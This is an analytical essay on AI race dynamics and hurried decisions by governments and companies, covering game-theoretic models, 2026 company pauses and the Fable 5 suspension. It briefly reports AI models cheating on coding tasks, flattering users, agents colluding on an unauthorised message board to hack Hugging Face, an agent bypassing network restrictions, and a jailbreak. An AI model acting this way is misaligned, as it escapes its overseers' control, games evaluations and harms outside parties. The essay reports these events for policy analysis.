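A government unwilling to bomb a rival's data centres can still try to build AGI first. Testing delays releases and tight security slows researchers down, so a developer that cuts back on either may finish sooner. Three game-theoretic models describe when developers would do this. The time left matters more in some of the models than in others, partly because they make different assumptions about what developers earn while they wait.

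### A race without a date

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

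A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here e is the enmity between teams, with a maximum of 1, and μ is how much the largest possible gap in skill counts relative to dropping every precaution. If the two count equally, μ is 1, and the chance of disaster at maximum enmity is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams at half the maximum enmity, the chance is zero.

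Better information raises the risk of disaster. When two bitter rivals know their own skill, or everyone's, the chance rises from 50% to 67%. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to take even fewer.

The model has no arrival date. Armstrong and colleagues mention duration only to say that in a race that takes some time, each team repeatedly trims its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. By that reasoning, a very short race might be safer because the teams would not have time to cut so far. But the model's other quantities may change as AGI gets closer. In 2013, teams were almost ignorant of their own ability because nobody knew how hard the task was. Developers close to building AGI know much more about theirs, which in this model adds to the danger. A long race could also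 attract more competitors or give existing ones time to merge.

### A near finish and a far one

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the length of the race in its model. Developers compete in pairs for supremacy in some field of AI, which takes W rounds of work to achieve. They share a market worth b in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize, B. A safe developer pays a cost each round. An unsafe one avoids that cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p a setback wipes out its gains. It may also get caught in any round and lose that round's income.

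A population of 100 simulated developers tends to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start out safe and then repeat their opponent's last move.

In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market is worth 4 per round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so speed matters most. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and developers care much more about their income along the way.

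When the finish is near, Han and colleagues find two thresholds for p, the probability that an unsafe developer loses the prize. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast but may lose it, so the group does better if everyone is safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. Each developer has a stronger incentive to be unsafe, because an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Safe behaviour therefore spreads by imitation only when p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s).

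If cutting corners makes work 1.5 times as fast, those risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful even without regulation. Below 33%, even the group as a whole gains from taking the risk. Between the two, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Adding competitors widens this middle range until no level of risk is high enough to make developers careful without regulation.

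When the end of the race is far away, safe developers usually prevail. Where a dilemma remains, developers facing a small risk can be too cautious for their own good, and Han and colleagues would encourage them to take more risks. But they measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff. This is a serious limitation for AGI, since an accident could hurt people who had no part in the race.

The paper concludes that the exact date isn't crucial, only whether the finish is near or far. In its model, a finish counts as near when the prize is large compared with ordinary income, however many years away it is. A race of a million rounds would have the same balance of incentives as the race of 100 rounds if its prize were ten thousand times larger. The model also has no discounting, so a distant prize keeps its full value. Leaders who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage might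 therefore behave as if the finish were near even if they expected it in 2050.

### Choosing once or every year

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), modelled two countries that can each develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe is greater.

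In the simplest version, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. If the gain is less than c, they are in a coordination game, in which joint restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other to keep to it. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner (A) and 20 to the loser (B), and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then gains 16, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10 and a coordination game if it is 20.

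Time plays no part in that version. In the repeated version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy called "grim trigger", in which each country restrains itself until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that cheats improves its chance of the prize only if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, the country loses the benefits of joint restraint in every later round.

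A near date therefore weakens restraint because cheating is more likely to win the prize and the punishment is likely to be shorter. In the comparison between restraint and cheating, the interim advantage of joint restraint over joint acceleration counts 19 times if the chance of arrival is 5% per round, but only once if it is 50%.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive helps sustain restraint. If both countries knew exactly which round would be the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in it. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. In strict logic, countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that was certain to end in 2040 would accelerate in 2027. Governments will never know the date that precisely, but they have less reason to hold back as they become surer of it.

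The model assumes that acceleration changes who wins but not when AGI arrives, so it leaves out an obvious effect of racing. It also assumes that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. If that chance rises as research accumulates, a state may expect restraint to collapse in a few years and see less point in restraint now.

### How near is too near: an illustration

A small example shows how the time left can decide the matter. The numbers are invented. Each year two states choose whether to race, and a state receives:

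| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 3 | −3 |
| State races | 8 | 1 |

At the end of each year AGI arrives with probability h and ends the game. Both states follow the grim-trigger strategy, and the yearly discount factor is 0.95. A state that keeps restraining itself gets 3 a year. A state that breaks the arrangement gets 8 once and then 1 a year, because its rival races too. Restraint is the better choice when

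0.95 × (1 − h) > (8 − 3) / (8 − 1)

The right-hand side is about 0.71, so restraint holds only if h is below about 25%, which means an expected wait of more than about four years. Restraint is worth more than cheating at h = 10% (20.7 versus 13.9), but less at h = 40% (7.0 versus 9.3).

So far AGI has brought the states nothing except an end to the game. Suppose it also gives the winner a lasting prize of 60, which is what 3 a year for ever is worth at this discount rate. The two states have equal chances of winning if they behave alike, but a state racing alone has a 75% chance. Restraint then needs a longer expected wait:

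| Situation | Restraint holds if h is below | Expected wait at that point |
|---|---|---|
| No prize | 25% | 4 years |
| No prize, and racing alone pays 20 instead of 8 | 6% | 17 years |
| No prize, and the rival takes two years to respond | 11% | 9 years |
| Prize of 60 | 17% | 6 years |
| Prize of 600 | 7% | 14.5 years |
| Prize of 60, and each state loses 20 if AGI arrives while either is racing | Holds at any h | None needed |

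In the last row, restraint would hold even if AGI were certain to arrive this year. A cheating state could gain 5 immediately and 15 in expected prize, but this total only equals the expected loss of 20. So if leaders fear a hurried AGI enough, a near date no longer gives them a reason to race. The row with a slow response shows how heavily restraint depends on inspection, as Abraham and colleagues also stress, because a state can't punish racing it hasn't noticed.

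### Brundage's evidence that speed leads to corner-cutting

Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that developers are already cutting corners, as the pessimistic models predict. He expects the consequences to get worse as governments adopt AI for national security. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

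Brundage's evidence on testing comes from system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. By 2025, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks before a release. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. Brundage accepts that companies had become more efficient at testing, but he argues that if this were the whole explanation, they would have fixed more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, sometimes cheated on programming problems.

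He cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years from being able to stop sophisticated state attackers, although they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Reportedly, a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and someone stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic had only just claimed to have protection against sophisticated non-state attackers.

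The security gap is better evidence for Brundage's view than the testing periods are. A company can test faster by hiring more testers, but it may take years to build a secure data centre and vet its staff, so rapid progress leaves a security gap even if nobody neglects safety.

Brundage also expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. This was too early for coding, because in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was still mid-2028. The prediction was closer for mathematics. In July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

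He also expected AI to have transformed cybersecurity and made biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025. As a precaution, OpenAI first treated a model as a "High" cybersecurity risk in February 2026, and it first placed one at its "Critical" level in September, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026). The evidence on biology is less clear. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but that a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

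His boldest prediction, that computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, can't be judged yet. Overall, he was right about the direction but often too early by at least months. His argument still holds with errors of that size, because safeguards that take years to build would still come too late.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

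Even if racing is dangerous for the world, a government might think that its own country gains from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute this. (They also worked with Rendall on the paper about AI races discussed above.) They begin by granting most of what advocates of racing believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and that it will give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. They then revise the payoffs in two steps:

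| Outcome for a state | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers of a race include AI systems seizing power, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that overwhelms society, and a gradual transfer of control to machines. Making AI do what its users want would remove only the first. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next.

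Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI down would also slow their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research. But laws and international agreements take time, and better AI does little to speed them up. In addition, much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

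Winning the race might not let the leader dominate, because a rival only slightly behind might have AI good enough to prevent it, and spies could steal the leader's model. A rapid feedback loop would raise the risk that no government stayed in control of the result, even if it seemed to guarantee a winning lead.

In the final column, racing alone is no better than joint restraint, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing no longer dominates. This is true only if a dominant choice must do better whatever the rival does. If the rival restrains itself, racing and restraint both give 3, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 and restraint 0. A government that could not influence its rival would therefore lose nothing by racing and might gain.

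Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on a state's influence over its rival. They argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. If the rival is certain to race when the state does, then with the numbers in the final column, restraint is better if it brings the rival's chance of racing below two-thirds. This threshold only illustrates the argument, because they attach importance only to the order of the numbers. They do not say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, which they consider unrealistic.

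The usual reply is that a developer that restrains itself lets a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

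This reply is persuasive against a long pause by a developer with a small lead. It is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks, or one that competitors are likely to match. Any company can also consider itself the careful one, so several companies could each use the same argument to justify racing the others.

The reply is stronger if AGI is near. A six-month pause is a quarter of the time left if AGI is two years away, but only a fortieth if it is twenty years away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather rely on agreements with inspections and penalties. Rivals need time to negotiate such agreements, so this advice is easiest to follow when AGI is still some way off.

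### What the leading companies did in 2026

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop if safeguards fell behind. The first version of its policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

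The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models even against the strongest states once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. It won't promise to do this alone. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before, which seems close to this threshold, although METR used a later period as its baseline.

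Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases, and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself in public. It also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. This resembles the conditionally safe strategy in Han and colleagues' model. When the end of the race is near, the risk must be just as high for that strategy to prevail over unsafe behaviour as for unconditional safety to do so, so the model gives little reason to expect the change to make competitors more careful. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

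In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

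These failures show that the companies could not reliably contain their systems, which supports Brundage's concern about safeguards. They are weaker evidence that rushing caused them, because a company with plenty of time could also have set up a test badly, though it might have had a better chance of finding the mistake.

Both companies then held back some of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | Whether work has resumed |
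|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Trial-and-error training to prepare its latest models for release | Yes, after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Yes, on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments | Probably: Anthropic described a pause of several weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No restart reported by early October |

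*Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's own. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

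The pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. In the RAND model's terms, the incidents probably made restraint more attractive by making the harm from hurrying look larger. But the companies acted after their safeguards had failed, which is a lower standard than Anthropic's old promise. OpenAI's August pauses were also short, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Because both companies paused in the same summer, each also had less to fear from the other than if it had paused alone.

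### Time pressure or ordinary competition

Companies sometimes cut corners even when nobody expects a final winner. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, although neither company thought the market for airliners was about to end. To show that a near arrival date makes developers drop safeguards, researchers would want evidence that developers who believed AGI was close dropped more safeguards because of that belief than they would have dropped just to keep their customers.

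The February change doesn't show this clearly. Anthropic gave its reasons as uncertainty about whether its models had crossed the old thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. None of these reasons requires believing that AGI is two years away instead of twenty. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as citing "the rapid advance of AI" and competitors "blazing ahead" when he explained the decision to Time magazine.

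There is better evidence that fast progress itself causes problems. Anthropic found that studies of biological risk took so long that it had more powerful models by the time the studies finished. A company without rivals would have the same problem if it kept building at the same rate, and so would a developer whose systems were improving quickly but were still far from AGI.

Competition between companies with closely matched models therefore explains most of what happened in 2026, and rapid progress made its effects worse. Expectations about AGI probably contributed indirectly, because investors who expect huge returns fund more computers and more competitors. Clearer evidence of a direct effect would be a company with a comfortable lead weakening its safeguards as its own forecasts shortened. Without such a case, there is little reason to think a later arrival date would by itself restore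 longer testing periods, since companies would still be competing to sell this year's models.

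## Panicked responses by governments and companies

A panicked response is a major decision in which people believe they face a deadline and skip the usual checks or fail to consider alternatives. The term describes how they decide, regardless of whether the decision turns out well. Companies have reasons to rush this year's models to market that have little to do with when AGI arrives, but the expected date could still cause panic if leaders become convinced that only months remain.

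### How a panicked response develops

Suppose in 2027 American intelligence officers notice that a dozen of China's best AI researchers have stopped publishing and that a large Chinese data centre has doubled its electricity use. These signs are alarming but ambiguous, because the researchers may have joined either a secret state project or a company that keeps its methods to itself, and the data centre may have more customers.

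An adviser might tell the president that China could have AGI in six months. The estimate would combine a guess about what the researchers are doing with a guess about how much work remains, but people would start to plan around it.

Six months is too short to negotiate inspections or build a secure data centre, so the officials drop both ideas, however good they are. They consider only what a president can order at once, such as lifting safety rules, taking over private computers or sabotaging the Chinese project. If the adviser had said three years, they would still have considered the slower options.

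The officials also fear that China will learn of their alarm, and consultation takes time, so a handful of people decide in secret. This excludes the people most likely to spot the mistake, such as an academic who knows that the missing researchers left to start a robotics company.

Finally, the government commits itself to a crash programme that it cannot easily stop, because contracts and careers come to depend on it. China sees the spending and starts its own programme, which begins the race that the Americans had wrongly thought was already under way.

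Companies, like governments, can speed up when they panic. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In February 2023 they hurried to announce a rival chatbot, Bard. The promotional material contained a factual error about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Governments can also panic by imposing a sudden ban or seizing a company. A ban is easier to reverse than a crash programme, because nobody can withdraw the knowledge that a crash programme has produced. But a government that lifts a ban may keep the powers it took to impose it. Restrictions in one country can also lead to a crash programme in another. If the United States suddenly took over its leading AI companies to stop a leak, Chinese officials might think it was starting a military programme and start one of their own.

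### Telling panic from justified haste

Many quick decisions are sound. Four questions help to tell them apart from panicked ones:

- Did the decision-makers have evidence for the deadline, as well as for the danger?
- Did they compare their choice with milder ones, including waiting for more information?
- Did anyone who was free to disagree see the evidence first?
- Could they undo the decision, and did they set a date or condition for reviewing it?

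A "no" counts against a government or company only if it had time to do better. A government that learns of an attack an hour beforehand has no time for an inquiry. The answers must also be based on what people knew, or could have found out, when they decided.

A little arithmetic shows when a check is worth the wait. Let q be the probability that the alarm is true, D the extra harm from waiting if it is true, and C the harm from acting if it is false. If the check would settle the question, waiting for it is better when

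(1 − q) × C > q × D

Suppose the threat has a 30% chance of being real (q), acting on a false alarm would do 20 units of harm (C), and delaying the response to a real threat would do 40 (D). Waiting to check would prevent 14 units of harm on average and cause 12, so it is better to check first. If the deadline were closer and delay would do 60 units of harm, waiting would cause 18 on average, and it would be better to act immediately. Acting immediately would also be better if D were still 40 but leaders could find a step that is easy to reverse, with a C of only 5, because waiting would then prevent only 3.5 units of harm on average.

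A near deadline makes haste more reasonable, so a false belief in one is dangerous. It gives leaders a seemingly good reason to skip the check that would have shown them their mistake. When leaders are uncertain, their best move is often a small, reversible step that gives them time to learn more.

### The feared German bomb

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two crash programmes that the US started because it feared a rival who turned out not to be racing. It relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a book by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND.

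German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and several leading physicists in America had fled from Hitler. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to support atomic research. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942, six months before the Americans achieved their first chain reaction. Belfield writes that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Materials and workers were also scarce. Werner Heisenberg, the chief scientist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

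The German forecast was about right, since the American project took nearly four years from Roosevelt's approval to its first test in July 1945. Germany expected a long timeline and had a war to fight in the meantime, so it had little reason to race. The Americans raced because they feared that the timeline was short.

Their decision to begin meets most of the criteria for a sound response. They had real evidence of German ability, and more than two years passed between the letter and the approval. Belfield himself accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew.

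The failure came later, when nobody reviewed the reason for the project. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist who resigned, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. One reader of Belfield's essay replied that the others at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed anyway. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and three months later the United States used the bomb on Japan.

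Belfield suggests that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify the expense in peacetime. This is plausible but speculative. He also points out that the Soviet Union needed a great deal of stolen American work to test its own bomb by 1949.

The analogy with AGI is weakest when considering what would happen if leaders discovered their mistake. The atomic bomb had no customers, so the government could have ended the work by cutting its funding. AI companies sell their products and would keep building even if China stopped. In 1941 Germany was conquering Europe, and a delay could have lost the war. The United States and China are at peace, so pausing to check is easier to justify today. Racing by mistake may also do more harm with AGI, because AGI might pursue aims of its own, unlike a bomb.

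### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach America from Soviet territory, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a committee advising President Eisenhower delivered the Gaither Report, which warned of a "missile gap". If the Soviet Union built enough ICBMs quickly, it might destroy most of America's bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

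The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains a 1968 review by the intelligence official Howard Stoertz, gives the main forecasts. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the first correction. The final count comes from a late 1963 estimate, also published by the State Department.

| When analysts made the estimate | What they estimated | Number |
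|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | ICBMs the Soviet Union could have in service by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960 | Launchers it would probably have in mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | Launchers it had at that time | 10–25 |
| September 1961, US Air Force dissent | Launchers it had in mid-1961 | About 50 |
| Late 1963 | All the first-generation launchers it had ever deployed | 4, at one base |

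The forecast of February 1960 was thus 35 to 50 times the number of first-generation launchers that the Soviet Union deployed. The United States had about 40 ICBMs of its own in 1961, according to Ellsberg. (Belfield dates the correction to an estimate of 7 June 1961. The sharp reduction came in the September document, which revised the June one.)

The forecasters did not behave as if they were panicking. Stoertz records that the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959 and invited every agency to dissent. The Air Force often argued for higher numbers and the Army for lower ones. The forecasters erred by assuming that ICBMs were so valuable to the Soviet Union that its leaders would build as many as they could, and by deciding that a lack of firm evidence of missile bases did not mean there were none.

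The analysts knew that their evidence for the deadline was poor. In a note drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He added that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the threat was so serious and defence planners needed figures. British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw intelligence. A group of American specialists concluded in April 1960 that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site, but the official estimate did not change for more than a year.

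Belfield reports that the US government classified the correction above top secret, and he thinks this helped the myth of a missile gap persist. Nikita Khrushchev's boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages also helped. The American build-up did not slow after officials learned the truth.

Belfield estimates that the scare brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That may be an overestimate, because the United States had already tried to test an ICBM in June 1957, before the Soviet success. The scare could have changed how quickly America built missiles and how many it built, but it did not start the programme.

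In September 1961, analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their bulky first missiles and wait for a better model. By October 1963, the Soviet Union had between 105 and 120 operational ICBM launchers, not counting those at its test range. American officials had correctly predicted a large force but expected it at least two years too early. Leaders who expect AGI early could make the same kind of mistake.

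The comparison is poor in other ways. Launchers stand in fixed places, and spy satellite photographs eventually settled the argument about missiles, but satellites reveal little about progress in AI. On the other hand, the Soviet Union hid its missiles, while Chinese companies sell or give away many of their best models, so outsiders can test them. The missile analysts were also counting copies of a machine that already worked, whereas forecasters of AGI have to guess when researchers will solve unsolved problems.

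### From the commission's proposal to the order of June 2026

In 2022 Belfield predicted that a mistaken sprint to AGI would most likely be an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. He estimated the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak spending at about $84 billion a year. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, called for an AGI Manhattan Project.

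The proposal was not a panicked response, because the commission made it in an annual report that Congress could debate or ignore, and it committed no money. But anyone who acted on it would need to show that China was running a similar programme, and the public evidence for that is weak. Naming it after the Manhattan Project was also odd, because much of that project's urgency came from fear of a German programme that barely existed.

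The next scare came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model performed nearly as well as the best American ones at apparently much lower cost. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, and President Trump said the model was a wake-up call for American industry.

Investors sold quickly, but they could buy their shares back. Governments mostly took narrow steps. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, and several countries barred it from official devices, a ban they could easily lift. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day R1 appeared, and OpenAI and its partners announced the vast Stargate data-centre project the day after. Both came before the market fell, so the scare did not cause them.

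DeepSeek narrowed the debate. Many American commentators focused more on the developer's nationality and on export controls than on the risks of releasing powerful open-weight models, which would have been much the same if the company were American. This narrowing resembles the loss of options in a panicked response, though it led to no single hurried decision.

By 2026 the concern in Washington was hacking. Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports concerns that the first draft would make American companies less competitive. It also reports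 that the White House cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

Trump signed the shorter version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to qualify. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences.

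Officials had months to consider a stricter version, critics reached the president, and he chose the milder one, which is almost the opposite of a panicked crackdown. The reported worry was ordinary competitiveness, and nobody appears to have argued that AGI was too close to allow a 90-day review, so the shorter review probably wasn't a panicked attempt to move faster either.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

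Ten days later the same administration acted very differently. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of these safeguards, known as a "jailbreak".

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that other companies' models worried him too. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

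A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a government licence. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick issued the order, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it saw no other way to comply. The reason for the order is less clear. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the jailbreak to consist mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to Anthropic, the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5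 could find such flaws too.

Officials disagreed. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other department had reviewed the order, because this kind of letter does not require a review.

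Herrera and Nolan cite the Washington Post's reporting that the NSA wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had allowed about 50 more organisations to use Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also quarrelled with Anthropic over the military use of its models.

On the public evidence, the order comes closer to a panicked response than any other recent American decision. The model had already been on sale for three days, and nobody has explained why the matter could not wait more than 90 minutes. A delay would have added little danger if other models could do the same things, as cybersecurity experts said in an open letter to the administration, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The order was also very disruptive, with hundreds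 of millions of people losing access, according to Anthropic. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as the legal journal Just Security pointed out, so outsiders could not correct a mistake before it took effect.

The government's decision may not have been panicked. Officials say the government ran its own tests, and its results may be more worrying than the demonstration Anthropic saw. The decision was also less sudden than it looked if the NSA had been pressing for controls for some time. But that earlier pressure would make the timing harder to defend, because controls would have disrupted far fewer people before the launch than after it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

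The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to the German broadcaster DW. The order's effect on the government's powers may last longer. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit a model if they do not follow the voluntary scheme. That threat makes the scheme less voluntary. Lawyers doubt how far these powers reach. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and another specialist told Herrera and Nolan that the authority was very shaky.

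Officials were worried about hacking with a model that already existed, and none of the reasons they gave concerned the arrival of AGI. The episode is good evidence of how a government may clamp down on a powerful model at short notice, but it cannot show that forecasts of earlier AGI make this more likely.

OpenAI also responded quickly after its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, but without most of the signs of panic. Its pauses covered only particular kinds of work, which it could restart, and in September it named the condition for doing so.

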